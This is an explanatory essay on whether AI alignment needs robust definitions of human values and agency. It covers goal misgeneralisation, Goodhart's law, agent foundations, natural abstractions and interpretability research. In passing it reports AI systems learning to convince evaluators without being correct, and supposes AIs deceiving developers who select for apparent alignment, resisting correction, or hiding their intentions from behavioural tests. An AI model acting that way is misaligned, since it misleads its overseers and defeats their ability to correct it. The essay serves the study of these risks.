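# Can AI Alignment Rest on the Right Definitions of Human Values and Agency?

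## What the right abstractions would have to do

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, or in keeping with what people value. People use words like "values", "goal" and "agent" easily in conversation, but nobody has a mathematical definition of any of them that an engineer could build into a very capable system and rely on. One long-running disagreement in the field is whether alignment has to wait for such definitions or can be achieved without them.

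The word "alignment" has the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, but does not specify whose. According to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities, the literature contains many definitions, some of them incompatible. A common one requires an AI's "goals, values, and behaviours" to be consistent with what its makers intended. But scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals or values today's leading systems have, if any, so in practice current research works only on behaviour.

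### A wrong target and a wrongly learned one

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing a goal into it line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs score well on some measure. In reinforcement learning, that measure is a reward, a number the system receives for doing well.

The developers may choose a bad measure, which researchers call goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The developers may also choose a good measure and still get a system that pursues a different goal, because that goal earned just as much reward during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The standard example is a game-playing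 agent whose training levels always had a coin in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the reward was correct, since the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. A system can have both faults at once.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world. During training, it had shared the world with a partner that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that followed a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and collected penalty after penalty, even though its observations included the penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. That was a much milder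 failure, because an agent that does nothing scores about zero, while the agent that skilfully followed the wrong partner scored well below zero.

Shah and colleagues had to define a goal in order to distinguish a misdirected agent from a broken one. They chose a purely behavioural definition, under which behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well. Both "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner" fit what the agent did in training. More varied training can resolve this kind of ambiguity. In another of their environments, agents trained on 25-step games kept hoarding shields after the monsters were gone, while agents trained on 100-step games, which included monster-free stretches, did not. But someone has to know which situations to add to training, and a definition of goals based on the system's internal workings might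 help them work that out.

### Proxies, models and concepts

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what somebody really wants. In his essay *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth shows how proxies fail with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made heaps of tiny, useless ones. They then switched to rewarding total weight, and it made nails that were more like lumps of steel. The story is an example of Goodhart's law, the rule that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises for it. Wentworth thinks the law applies to both kinds of training failure. A badly chosen reward is a proxy for what the developers want, and a wrongly learned goal is a proxy for the reward. Both proxies look fine until a capable system optimises hard for them.

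To optimise is to search a range of options for one that scores highly on some function. When the scores express how much an agent prefers each outcome, the function is a utility function. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest average score, weighting each outcome by its probability. It has to predict those outcomes using its world model, an internal representation of how its surroundings work. An ontology is the set of concepts a mind or model uses to represent the world. A change of ontology can leave a goal without a clear meaning. For example, someone whose only goal was to conserve phlogiston, the substance early chemists believed fire released, would not have known what to do after the discovery of oxygen.

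A latent variable is a quantity that we infer rather than observe directly. We can't see a coin's bias, for example, but we can estimate it fairly well from a few hundred tosses. Human values, if they are a definite thing, would also be latent, since we infer other people's values from what they do and say. An abstraction is a summary of some part of the world that keeps only what matters elsewhere, as the temperature of a gas summarizes the motions of its molecules. Wentworth thinks that abstractions depend mostly on how the world is structured, so quite different minds might arrive at the same ones. His later work on "natural latents" looks for conditions under which they must.

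### A formula, a pointer and a theory of agency

People who talk about finding "the right abstraction" for alignment may mean any of these, and can easily shift from one meaning to another.

The formula would be an explicit function that takes a description of the world and returns how good it is. The best-known argument against a short formula comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment. The Arbital encyclopaedia entry *Complexity of value* illustrates it with an imagined exchange in which programmers try to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When the programmers correct it, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. Each correction adds a fact that the earlier ones did not imply. A companion claim is that value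 is fragile, so a nearly complete formula may be worth very little. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine digits of a friend's ten-digit phone number correctly, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the friend.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post *Value is Fragile* (2009) raised a good objection in the comments. The chess computer Deep Blue scored positions with a function of some 8,000 parts, but someone who lost them all could build an equally good function from the single aim of winning at chess. Human values might likewise serve a simpler purpose. Another commenter replied that if Deep Blue had enjoyed the 8,000 parts for their own sake, it would have had no reason to care what its programmers were after. This reply is convincing about which things people care about, but it doesn't settle how many there are. Arbital concedes that nobody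 can firmly establish the complexity of value without first settling some questions in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about.

A pointer would pick out values without listing them. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an early one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, roughly that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought better. In Wentworth's example, nobody wrote down what makes a good nail, but competition and concern for their reputations led sellers to work it out and supply it. In assistance games, a more recent approach, an AI treats the user's goals as unknown and tries to infer them while acting on them. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* notes that nobody has settled how to define a user's true goals when the user's preferences are malleable or incomplete, or when the process of asking partly creates them. Other pointers aim at something easier than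 values, such as "do what I mean", or corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown.

A theory of agency would let someone examine a physical system, such as a brain or a neural network, and work out whether it has goals and a world model, and which ones. Wentworth came to this through the bacterium *E. coli*, as he explains in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Sensor molecules on the cell's surface let it track whether sugar is becoming more or less concentrated as it swims. It keeps going while the concentration rises, but when the concentration falls it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This is enough to bring a whole tray of bacteria to a sugar cube. Biologists describe the cell as gathering information and making decisions, but their models are equations for chemical reactions with some feedback loops,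 and they have no method for working out the goal from the equations. The same problem arises with neural networks, which involve far more numbers.

Economics and computer science already have a theory of agents as maximisers of expected utility. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain why this theory fits badly with agents that live inside the world they act on. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who acts in the real world. Alexei is outside his game, so he can hold all of it in his head, he interacts with it only through a controller and a screen, and he never has to think about himself. The best formal model of a reasoner like him, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every computable environment and is itself uncomputable. Emmy is smaller than her environment, so she can't hold a complete model of it in her head. She is made of the same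 stuff as everything else, so she can improve or damage herself. Her choice is also a fact about the world, which makes it unclear what it means for her to compare her options.

Their five-and-ten problem shows how bad this can get. An agent that knows its own program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it searches for proofs about what would follow from each choice. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0". If a proof of P existed, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent didn't take the $10 and in logic a false premise implies anything. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this in its own logic. By Löb's theorem, any such statement is provable, so given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

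Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's difficulties into four topics, which they regard as aspects of a single problem. Decision theory covers what it means for an agent like her to choose. Embedded world-models are about reasoning with a model much smaller than the world. Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a smarter successor and wants it to stay faithful, which is roughly humanity's position with advanced AI. Subsystem alignment is about keeping an agent's parts from pursuing their own goals, and a training process that produces a system with an unintended goal has failed at a version of it.

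Advocates of this work think a formula or a pointer would be of little use without it. Even a perfect formula, used as a reward, could produce a system that pursues something else, as the sphere-visiting agent did, and to rule that out someone has to identify the goal inside the network. A pointer moves the difficulty to the person, because "whatever this person values" does not refer to anything definite until there is some way to tell values from habits and mistakes in a brain. Researchers also cannot define the parts of agency one at a time. On AXRP, Wentworth compares the task to Newton's. Newton had to work out force, mass and acceleration together, and the sign of success was an equation relating them, F = ma. A definition of "goal" would similarly depend on definitions of optimisation, world model and abstraction. The argument is plausible but well short of a proof, since markets supplied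 good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets.

### How the search began

Yudkowsky wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By his own account, the text was badly out of date within two days. His posts on the complexity and fragility of value followed later in the 2000s. If values were too complicated to write down, an AI would have to learn them, and nobody could say precisely what such a learner was. MIRI studied this question during the 2010s under the name "agent foundations", and *Embedded Agency* surveys the obstacles its researchers had met by 2019.

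Wentworth reached similar questions from biology and finance. From 2020 he concentrated on abstraction, because he thought that goals and world models are about things like trees and people, so a theory of agency needs an account of what such things are. His 2022 essay used the term "True Name" for a formal definition that keeps matching a concept even under strong optimisation; "robust definition" is a plainer term. *Agent foundations*, an essay by a practitioner, describes this kind of work as not really mathematics, which does not require its axioms to reflect anything real, or science, where a simple theory is justified by predicting observations.

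### Where researchers part

Researchers take four positions on this programme. Wentworth and others in the MIRI tradition hold that people need robust definitions of the relevant concepts before anyone can safely optimise hard for them. A more hopeful group expects trained models to already contain good enough versions of the concepts, which researchers would then have to find and connect to the system's planning. Sceptics about values doubt that there is anything definite to define. Others think alignment can do without exact definitions by using methods that never make a system optimise a single target to the extreme.

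Much of the dispute over exactness is about whether an approximate target is good enough. It is if the proxy never differs from the true utility by more than a small amount ε, because maximising the proxy then gives a true utility within 2ε of the maximum. In the discussion beneath *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth makes the underlying point that the danger lies in proxies that fail to generalise, such as those that are accurate only under familiar conditions. Finding the target inside a trained model depends on whether different minds share concepts and whether human values are among the shared ones. A network could have the same concepts of trees and temperatures as people do and still have no concept that corresponds to "what people value". It is also unclear whether agency can be defined at all. If it cannot, it is hard to say what it would mean for a network to have the right goal,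 or for a person to have values that the network could get right.

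## The case for definitions that hold under optimisation

*Why Agent Foundations?* starts from a plan that Wentworth calls obvious and stupid, in which people label plans, actions or outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI to pursue the good ones. Even if they could do this cheaply and at any scale, the labels would still be proxies, because they record what looked good to the person labelling. In ordinary life, things that look good mostly are good, but this becomes less reliable when somebody works hard to make them look good. For example, cooks who compete for attention on Instagram make elaborately arranged burgers and milkshakes that are awkward to eat and taste mediocre. A powerful AI that worked far harder on appearances might build what Wentworth calls a "Potemkin village world", which only looks good and perhaps contains no living people, since real people sometimes look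 unhappy.

Perfect labels would not prevent goal misgeneralisation. Wentworth compares the problem to human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced humans who use condoms.

Wentworth thinks some formal definitions keep matching their concept however hard anyone optimises for them. The rest of his case depends on this claim, which contradicts the common view that every measure is a proxy, so any definition we write down will eventually fail under optimisation. If the concepts that alignment needs have definitions that hold, researchers should look for them, because developers who optimise hard for anything else are relying on luck.

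He admits that luck is possible. The one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length, seemed secure long before anyone could prove it. But people also repeatedly got encryption and markets wrong, often disastrously, because it is hard to tell which conditions matter. A one-time pad, for example, stops being secure if the sender reuses the key. A badly aligned AI would look fine at first, so its makers might not discover the condition they had missed until it was too late.

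### Correlation and mutual information

Wentworth illustrates a definition that holds under optimisation with a secure electronic device that leaks a faint radio signal. The engineers ensure that the leak has zero correlation with the signals inside the device, but an adversary still extracts information from it using more elaborate statistics. If the engineers had achieved zero mutual information instead, the leak would have been useless to any adversary.

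For example, let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal be Y = X². Correlation is rescaled covariance, and covariance is the average of XY minus the average of X times the average of Y. Here XY is X³, which averages 0, and X also averages 0, so the covariance is 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0. The correlation is therefore also 0, and the device passes the engineers' test.

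But an adversary who learns Y can guess X correctly twice as often. Without Y, they would be right one time in three. If Y is 0, they know that X is 0. If Y is 1, X is equally likely to be −1 or 1, so they guess right half the time. Their overall success rate is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

Mutual information measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. X has three equally likely values, so it starts with log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty. Learning that Y = 0 removes all of it, and learning that Y = 1, which happens two-thirds of the time, leaves one bit. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.667 bits, so the mutual information is 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits.

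If the mutual information were zero, X and Y would be independent. The adversary's odds for each value of X would stay at one in three whatever they heard, and no calculation on Y could improve them, because anything computed from Y alone would also be independent of X. Independence rules out every method of predicting X from Y, including methods nobody has invented yet, whereas zero correlation rules out only predictions that use a straight line.

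Readers of the essay found several problems with this. One pointed out that a leak can share no information with a secret and still reveal it when combined with something else. Suppose the secret key K is a random bit, the device's electricity use E is another, and the radio signal R is 1 exactly when K and E differ. Neither R nor E alone contains any information about K, but someone who has both can work it out. So the engineers need zero mutual information between the key and everything the adversary can observe, taken together. They have no theorem for listing everything the adversary can observe, and they might overlook the device's vibrations, or a magnetic coupling between two parts they had treated as separate. The definition protects them against unforeseen ways of using a known signal but not against unknown signals, although they can use a proof's explicit assumptions to see where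 to look.

Another reader objected that no physical system has exactly zero mutual information, and that nobody could confirm it from samples if one did. If two fair coins are each tossed three times and both land heads, heads, tails, a naive estimate gives 0.918 bits of mutual information, the same as for X and Y, although the true value is zero. Wentworth replied that engineers can design for a property that is hard to compute in general. No program can decide for every other program whether it will stop, yet programmers regularly write code without infinite loops. The objector answered that programmers can read their code, whereas we know physical hardware only from a finite number of measurements. Somebody else pointed out that engineers know a good deal about how hardware works, and that a thick enough lead wall reduces the signal to a tolerable level.

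The defenders have the stronger argument, because a small amount of mutual information does only a small amount of harm. By Pinsker's inequality, a leak of 0.001 bits can raise an adversary's chance of guessing the secret in one attempt by at most about two percentage points. Zero correlation guarantees no such limit, and in the example the adversary's chances doubled despite it. Engineers still have to track the total leakage, because a thousand leaks of 0.001 bits about the same secret could add up to a whole bit.

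The example's relevance to alignment is less clear. The engineers are trying to contain an enemy, while alignment researchers want to build a system that isn't one. One defender accepted this and argued that an AI on our side would use its abilities to keep the plan on course rather than exploit every tiny flaw. That is reasonable, but it weakens the case for perfect definitions, since a helpful system could tolerate imperfect ones. The defender also conceded that Wentworth had not argued that alignment is achievable by guessing the right definitions. The example does refute the idea that every measure must fail under optimisation pressure, but it gives no reason to think that "human values" resembles "information" in this respect.

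### From values to the parts of an agent

Anyone who tries to define values soon needs other definitions too. Wentworth illustrated this with an imaginary conversation. A philosopher begins a question with "Alice and Bob both want an apple", and an alignment researcher interrupts to ask what "wanting" is. Perhaps it means steering towards outcomes that score highly on a utility function, which brings in optimisation and goals. In the standard theory, the inputs to that function are variables in Alice's world model, so the researcher needs to know what a world model is. He then asks what makes a variable correspond to a real apple rather than to a pattern in Alice's senses, because a machine that wanted the pattern could be satisfied with a picture. That leads to the question of what a real apple is, and so to abstraction.

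*Why Agent Foundations?* also lists counterfactuals, meaning what would happen if an agent chose differently, and embeddedness, which is Emmy's situation in *Embedded Agency*.

An AI acting in the real world receives only sensor readings, and somebody or something has to find the apples in them. A chess program doesn't have this problem, because the rules of chess define its pieces. One reader thought the researcher was being pedantic, since a programmer could represent an apple as an object with a single property, its owner, and give Alice a utility of 1 whenever the owner is Alice. This works in a simulation, where the programmer decides what counts as an apple.

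Some of these concepts may not have robust definitions. One sceptical reader asked what the True Name of a crab or a ghost would be. The reader also noted that the Standard Model covers all the physics that matters for protein folding, but scientists still needed AlphaFold, a trained neural network, to predict how proteins fold. The reply was that concepts tend to look messy until someone finds the clean version. Newton's early notes on optics are mostly lists of facts, and it is clear only in hindsight which ones mattered. "How crab-like things use abstractions to achieve their goals" may be a better thing to define than "crab".

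Wentworth's confidence comes partly from biology. As a student, he told his adviser that some of their research goals were unrealistic because living things were too messy, and he later decided that he had been completely wrong. If many clever people with strong incentives failed to find a clean definition, he would count that as evidence of real messiness. But he thinks few people have the skill to find one, so he treats the failures so far as weak evidence, which makes his optimism hard to test for now.

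A definition can also be exact and describe the wrong thing. Researchers have a precise theory of "tiling agents", which build successors only when they can prove certain things about them. But people care whether the successor is safe, and the proofs matter only if they help with that. Another reader noted that theorems by Kenneth Arrow and others rule out the most natural definitions of collective values. He expected that anyone looking for a robust definition would find one of something else and have to give that a new name. If this happened with human values and nobody noticed, a system could optimise a robust definition of the wrong thing, with terrible results. To guard against this, Wentworth requires both proofs and experiments showing that whatever fits the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

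How much alignment needs such definitions depends on how much pressure they would have to withstand. One reader suggested treating how strongly training pushes capable systems to resist correction as an unknown quantity. If it is zero, alignment happens by default. If it is moderate, better versions of today's methods may keep systems in check. Everything depends on getting the definitions right only if it is extreme. Wentworth's argument is strongest in the extreme case, but it doesn't establish that we are in that case.

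### Whether theory has to come first

In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell give a more general reason for starting with theory. They argue that engineering usually works well where people already understand the foundations, and that trial and error rarely gets far until theory has narrowed down the options. AlphaFold fits this claim poorly, and so do large language models, which developers improved mainly by making them bigger and testing them. But those developers could easily measure whether they were succeeding. Trial and error gives much worse guidance if a dangerous system looks just like a safe one until it is powerful, so the argument is stronger for alignment than for engineering in general.

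Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) describes this kind of theory, which would explain a real phenomenon, agency, almost entirely through mathematics. Altair sees no need to examine any particular material, because agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a system is made of. He can't experiment on very powerful agents, because they don't exist and would be too dangerous to build for the purpose. He also thinks today's AI models don't yet show the phenomenon he is studying. In his view, researchers already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of learning algorithms, but don't understand what those laws imply, including how many of the resulting systems would seek power or resources whatever their final goals.

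Altair takes the theory of computation as his model. He thinks people in Charles Babbage's day could have worked it out without knowing anything about transistors, and that Alan Turing did not need experiments for his 1936 paper. He also described Turing as trying to understand computation in order to build better computers, but readers pointed out that Turing was solving a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. Turing is therefore a less apt model for a researcher with a practical purpose. Still, his theory turned out to be enormously useful even though it had no practical aim, which is some encouragement for Altair.

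The longest reply to the essay came from an anonymous critic, who argued that computation may be a lucky exception, since we remember the elegant theories that turned out to describe the world and forget the many that didn't. We can study humans and AI models, and the models are easy to experiment on. If we can learn nothing about either from a theory of agency, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first really powerful AI. To show how badly analogies with physics can mislead, the critic quoted the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had once said that sociologists studying happiness would gain little from ever more elegant equations. Ngo replied that he had since changed his mind dramatically and now thought people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

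Nate Showell, another reader, compared the field to string theory, saying it makes no testable predictions about current or near-future systems. Altair said he wants such predictions but has no theory ready to make them. Cole Wyeth offered an example from his own work. He had predicted that language models, without extra training, would be reasonably good at approximating an idealised form of prediction that favours patterns short programs can generate, and an experiment apparently supported this. He called the evidence very loose, but his example shows that people with a background in this sort of theory can test ideas on existing models.

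The dispute became sharper in 2026. The post *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* compares parts of the field to the work of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who dressed up metaphors in algebra. Its example is the researcher Andrew Critch's work on "boundaries", which starts with an employee keeping work out of their private life and ends with a formalism of probabilistic barriers between systems. The post approves of the idea but doubts that the mathematics makes it clearer. In the comments, someone who had lectured on the field asked why researchers had not tried its theories on real models, for instance by checking whether ChatGPT follows any of the field's decision theories. The attempts this commenter had seen mostly amounted to asking models questions, which requires no theory of agency. A defender replied that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it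 exists, and that researchers who study current models may be choosing what is easy to study over what matters.

*Bunk in AF* (agent foundations), a post from June 2026, rejects the compromise that the field just needs "more empirical grounding". It argues that either a self-contained theory of agency is possible, in which case it needs no experiments, or there is no such field and the useful parts belong elsewhere. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, from the same month, argues that nobody has shown which is true, since no result so far makes the goal feel closer and the people who give up on it have never proved it unreachable. The post suggests first asking how general the theory is meant to be. Some facts about computation hold for any possible machine, others concern what is practical in our universe, and others apply only to actual chips. A theory of agency would have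 to belong at some such level, and nobody has established which.

The choice in *Bunk in AF* is too stark, even for computation. Once Turing had defined his machines, he could prove theorems about them without looking at the world. But the claim that his definition captures what people mean by "computable" is not a theorem. People believe it because every other reasonable definition turned out to be equivalent and because no device has ever computed something that a Turing machine can't. Altair admits that he is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones, and observation can help with that. Wentworth and Lorell already check their mathematics of abstraction against ordinary physical systems such as gases, where physicists know which summaries work.

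### Programmes built on formal specifications

Guaranteed safe AI is an attempt to use formal definitions directly. Its developers write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. An AI's plan goes ahead only if a verifier can prove that it meets the specification in that model. The guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification, so if either relies on a proxy, a plan could pass verification and still be unsafe.

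Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme of this kind, Safeguarded AI, which David Dalrymple led at first. Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan of early 2024 was to demonstrate that the most advanced AI could deliver economic benefits in business and in safety-critical fields. One part of the programme was to build mathematical tools, and another was to develop AI that could use them. ARIA (2025) announced in November, just before applications closed, that it was stopping the second phase of the AI work. The programme's leaders thought they would probably select no team. After watching the last four or five leading models, they also thought many of the capabilities they needed would soon arrive anyway.

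ARIA kept formal specifications as a goal but moved its effort to the tools, and Ammann has since taken over as programme director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. These are sensible places to start, because engineers can often state exactly what a chip or software must never do. Success there would show that AI can work to a formal specification, but it would not help anyone write one for human values. Dalrymple sounds cautious about the larger ambition. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) reports a Guardian interview in which he warned that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time. He thought the most realistic course for now was technical work to control AI and limit the damage.

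### Whether the theory can arrive in time

When Altair published his essay, he had been working on his theory for a little over three years and said he would not be surprised to need a few more. In *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell describe one solid foothold, their work on natural latents, and say they don't know what the next one will look like. They can use their mathematics to suggest which quantities belong in a high-level description of a system, such as the energy of a gas, but it gives them much less information about the laws connecting those quantities. They know even less about how a neural network comes to represent the quantities. One reader thought that progress was slow compared with Wentworth's earlier forecasts and that he was generalising from too few examples.

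AI might speed up this work. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were producing a lot of research-level mathematics, some of it with computer-checkable proofs. Wentworth and Lorell wrote their plan before most of this happened, but they already expected to outsource some of the work to AI if time was short. Even so, they think human understanding will be the main bottleneck, because somebody has to tell real progress from "slop".

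The flood of new mathematics doesn't refute this case. A proof checker confirms only that a theorem follows from its definitions. It could verify that X and X² have zero covariance when X is symmetric about zero, but not that covariance is the wrong measure of dependence between them. An AI could, however, produce thousands of equally simple counterexamples to a proposed definition of "goal" or "manipulation", and people can grasp a counterexample much faster than they can evaluate a theory. AI could therefore help researchers reject bad definitions quickly. Deciding whether a surviving definition is good enough to build into a powerful system is much harder to delegate to an AI, especially if that AI might itself be misaligned.

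If the theory will take decades, the remaining option is to delay the systems that need it. In the discussion of *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, the author and a defender of the field agreed that preventing superintelligence for now matters more than theory or experiments. The author thought that if a treaty froze AI at its 2026 level, researchers might establish empirically that one particular successor was safe, which should be easier than solving alignment for every possible system. Another reader doubted that it would be much easier, because no behavioural test can rule out that a model is hiding its intentions.

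## The case for finding the target inside a trained model

If nobody can write down a definition of human values in time, developers might be able to use one that an AI has already learned. A system that accurately predicts what people write, buy and complain about has to represent much of what they care about. Developers would then only have to find the relevant concept inside the system and get the system to pursue it.

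Wentworth points out in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that a model's predictive power alone doesn't tell anyone where to find a concept inside it. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a group of people could predict everything they did, so in a sense it would contain their values, but nobody would know which part of it represented those values. Trees would be just as hard to find in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet trained neural networks often have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that real networks are far too small to track molecules, so they have to predict from summaries, and "tree" is a very good summary that leaves out the exact bark pattern and keeps what one tree can tell you about other trees.

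### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this idea to concepts in general. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay on its implications, divides it into three claims:

- The physical world abstracts well, meaning that the information about a system that matters far away from it is much smaller than a full description of the system.
- These small summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language.
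- A wide variety of minds would come to use the same summaries.

A box of gas illustrates why different minds might agree. As Wentworth and Lorell explain in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds, so an observer who is even slightly unsure at the start soon loses track of them all. The observer can then predict the gas's behavior only from its total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. A superintelligence with imperfect instruments would rely on the same three quantities as a physicist.

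It is much less clear that every useful concept is like this. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader separated a "unique" version of the hypothesis from a "useful" one. In the unique version, each thing has one natural summary, so an AI's concepts would match ours. In the useful version, each thing has several good summaries but not too many, so an AI that learned a lot of concepts would probably have ours among them, and somebody would have to work out which they were. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) makes a weaker claim still. It argues that minds converge on concepts as sharks and dolphins converged on similar shapes, because they face similar pressures, so a change of architecture or training could undo the match. If that is right, a concept researchers find in today's models might be missing from their successors. Wentworth and Lorell's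 theorems about natural latents give conditions under which two minds must share a concept, and other researchers have tried to measure how far real networks share concepts.

### Alignment by default

In 2020, Wentworth asked whether ordinary deep learning might produce an aligned AI without any special effort. In his scenario, a network first learns to predict the world. He thought there was about a 70% chance that it would pick up a simple representation of human values in the process. Developers then train a second system, which has access to the first, on examples that people have labelled according to what they want. The labels are only a proxy, but the system may find it easiest to score well by using the existing representation of values. Wentworth put the chance of this at 10–20% if the first step succeeded. Together these figures give 7–14%, and his overall estimate was about 10%.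 He put the long-term chance at perhaps half that, because people would have to rely on the AI to align its successors without any sure way to tell whether it was aligned itself.

A reviewer of the essay illustrated how a few labels might be enough. If someone who doesn't speak your language pointed to two power outlets in turn, you would assume they meant power outlets, not places where you shouldn't stick a screwdriver. Another reviewer put this in terms of learning theory. Observations of the world are plentiful and labels are scarce, so a system that has already learned good concepts from the observations needs fewer labels. But it still needs some labels and a correct assumption about how they relate to values.

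The scenario is most likely to fail at that assumption. The labels come from people, and a system that can form a concept of human values can probably also form a concept of what people say about those values. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that the second concept will usually predict the labels better. Wentworth hoped the labels would be too noisy for the system to pick up on the difference, but he admitted that labels good enough to single out values may always be good enough to reveal how people produced them.

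A rough calculation suggests that the window could be narrow. Suppose that what the labellers approve of differs from what is good in 1% of cases, and that random slips reverse 10% of the labels. Among 1,000 labels, about ten will concern cases where approval and values differ. Nine of those will probably match approval and one will match values. Each label is nine times as likely under the concept it matches, so the evidence favours approval by 9⁸ to one, or about 43 million to one. With only 100 labels, there would be about one such case, and the evidence would favour approval by about nine to one. If the system started out favouring values by a million to one, because that concept was easier to use, values would still be ahead after 100 labels but behind after 1,000. Real networks don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but random noise only delays the problem, because the labellers' systematic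 mistakes can still be detected despite it.

Developers would also try several training methods and keep the AIs that seemed to behave well. Wentworth expected deception to be the main way this would go wrong. An AI could deceive developers without intending to, because they would be selecting AIs for appearing aligned.

Wentworth later added that he is confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that human values are, because they vary more between cultures. He said nearly everyone he had talked to about the essay had missed this distinction. His doubt about values makes his original 70% estimate hard to rely on, and some researchers doubt that a natural concept of human values exists.

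### Retargeting the search

*Alignment By Default* relies on training to connect the AI's behaviour to the right concept. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed that researchers make the connection themselves, which he called retargeting the search. The plan requires the AI to contain a general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to achieve many different goals and stores the current goal in some identifiable place. The AI must also contain a concept worth aiming at, such as human values, corrigibility or what the user intends. Researchers would find both and rewire the search so that the concept became its goal.

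If this worked, it would prevent goal misgeneralisation, because researchers wouldn't be relying on rewards to instil the right goal. They would still have to choose the goal. Wentworth suspected that an AI's internal concepts could express "user intention" more easily than "human values", and that researchers would probably have to compose the target from several concepts. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* raises the possibility that the model contains the concepts we want, but that they are very fuzzy. Researchers would also have to repeat the rewiring throughout training, so that a half-formed search process didn't start pursuing something else. Even then, Wentworth didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because aiming at nearly the right target could be fatal.

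The longest argument in the comments was about whether the search process would exist. One sceptic pointed out that a system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the intelligence is in whatever came up with those plans, and that part may be useful only for the original goal. Another reader gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with rules of thumb for judging who is winning. If someone wanted it to collect as many pawns as possible instead, neither those rules nor its tables of solved endgames would help.

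Wentworth replied that a system can generate rules of thumb for new goals. For example, a program searching a maze for a route can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the destination to decide which paths to try first, whatever the destination is. He also thought people have a search process of this kind, and gave the example of a colleague who had, among other things, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. Such a person uses the same abilities on each new task. An AI might likewise have one search routine that calls itself to solve smaller problems. Researchers would then only have to change the goal of the outermost call.

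The sceptic accepted that a trained system could be built like that, but still expected real ones to be much more specialised. Wentworth's side fairly answers that the most dangerous systems will be those that can handle unfamiliar tasks, which are also the most likely to have a general search process. But a system can be general without being equally good at everything. A retargeted AI might pursue human values far less skilfully than it pursued its old goal, and lose out to unaltered AIs.

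Retargeting also needs very good tools for reading a model's internals, because a crude reading is no use to someone who has to rewire a goal. Even a crude reading could help in debate, a method in which AIs criticise each other's answers before a human judge. One AI could use it to warn that the other seemed to be thinking about making pathogens.

### What researchers have found inside networks

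The best evidence that networks learn to search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull the boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. They trained simple classifiers to read, from the network's internal activity, which way it would next push a box off each square. Together these readings formed a plan, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The plan became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving.

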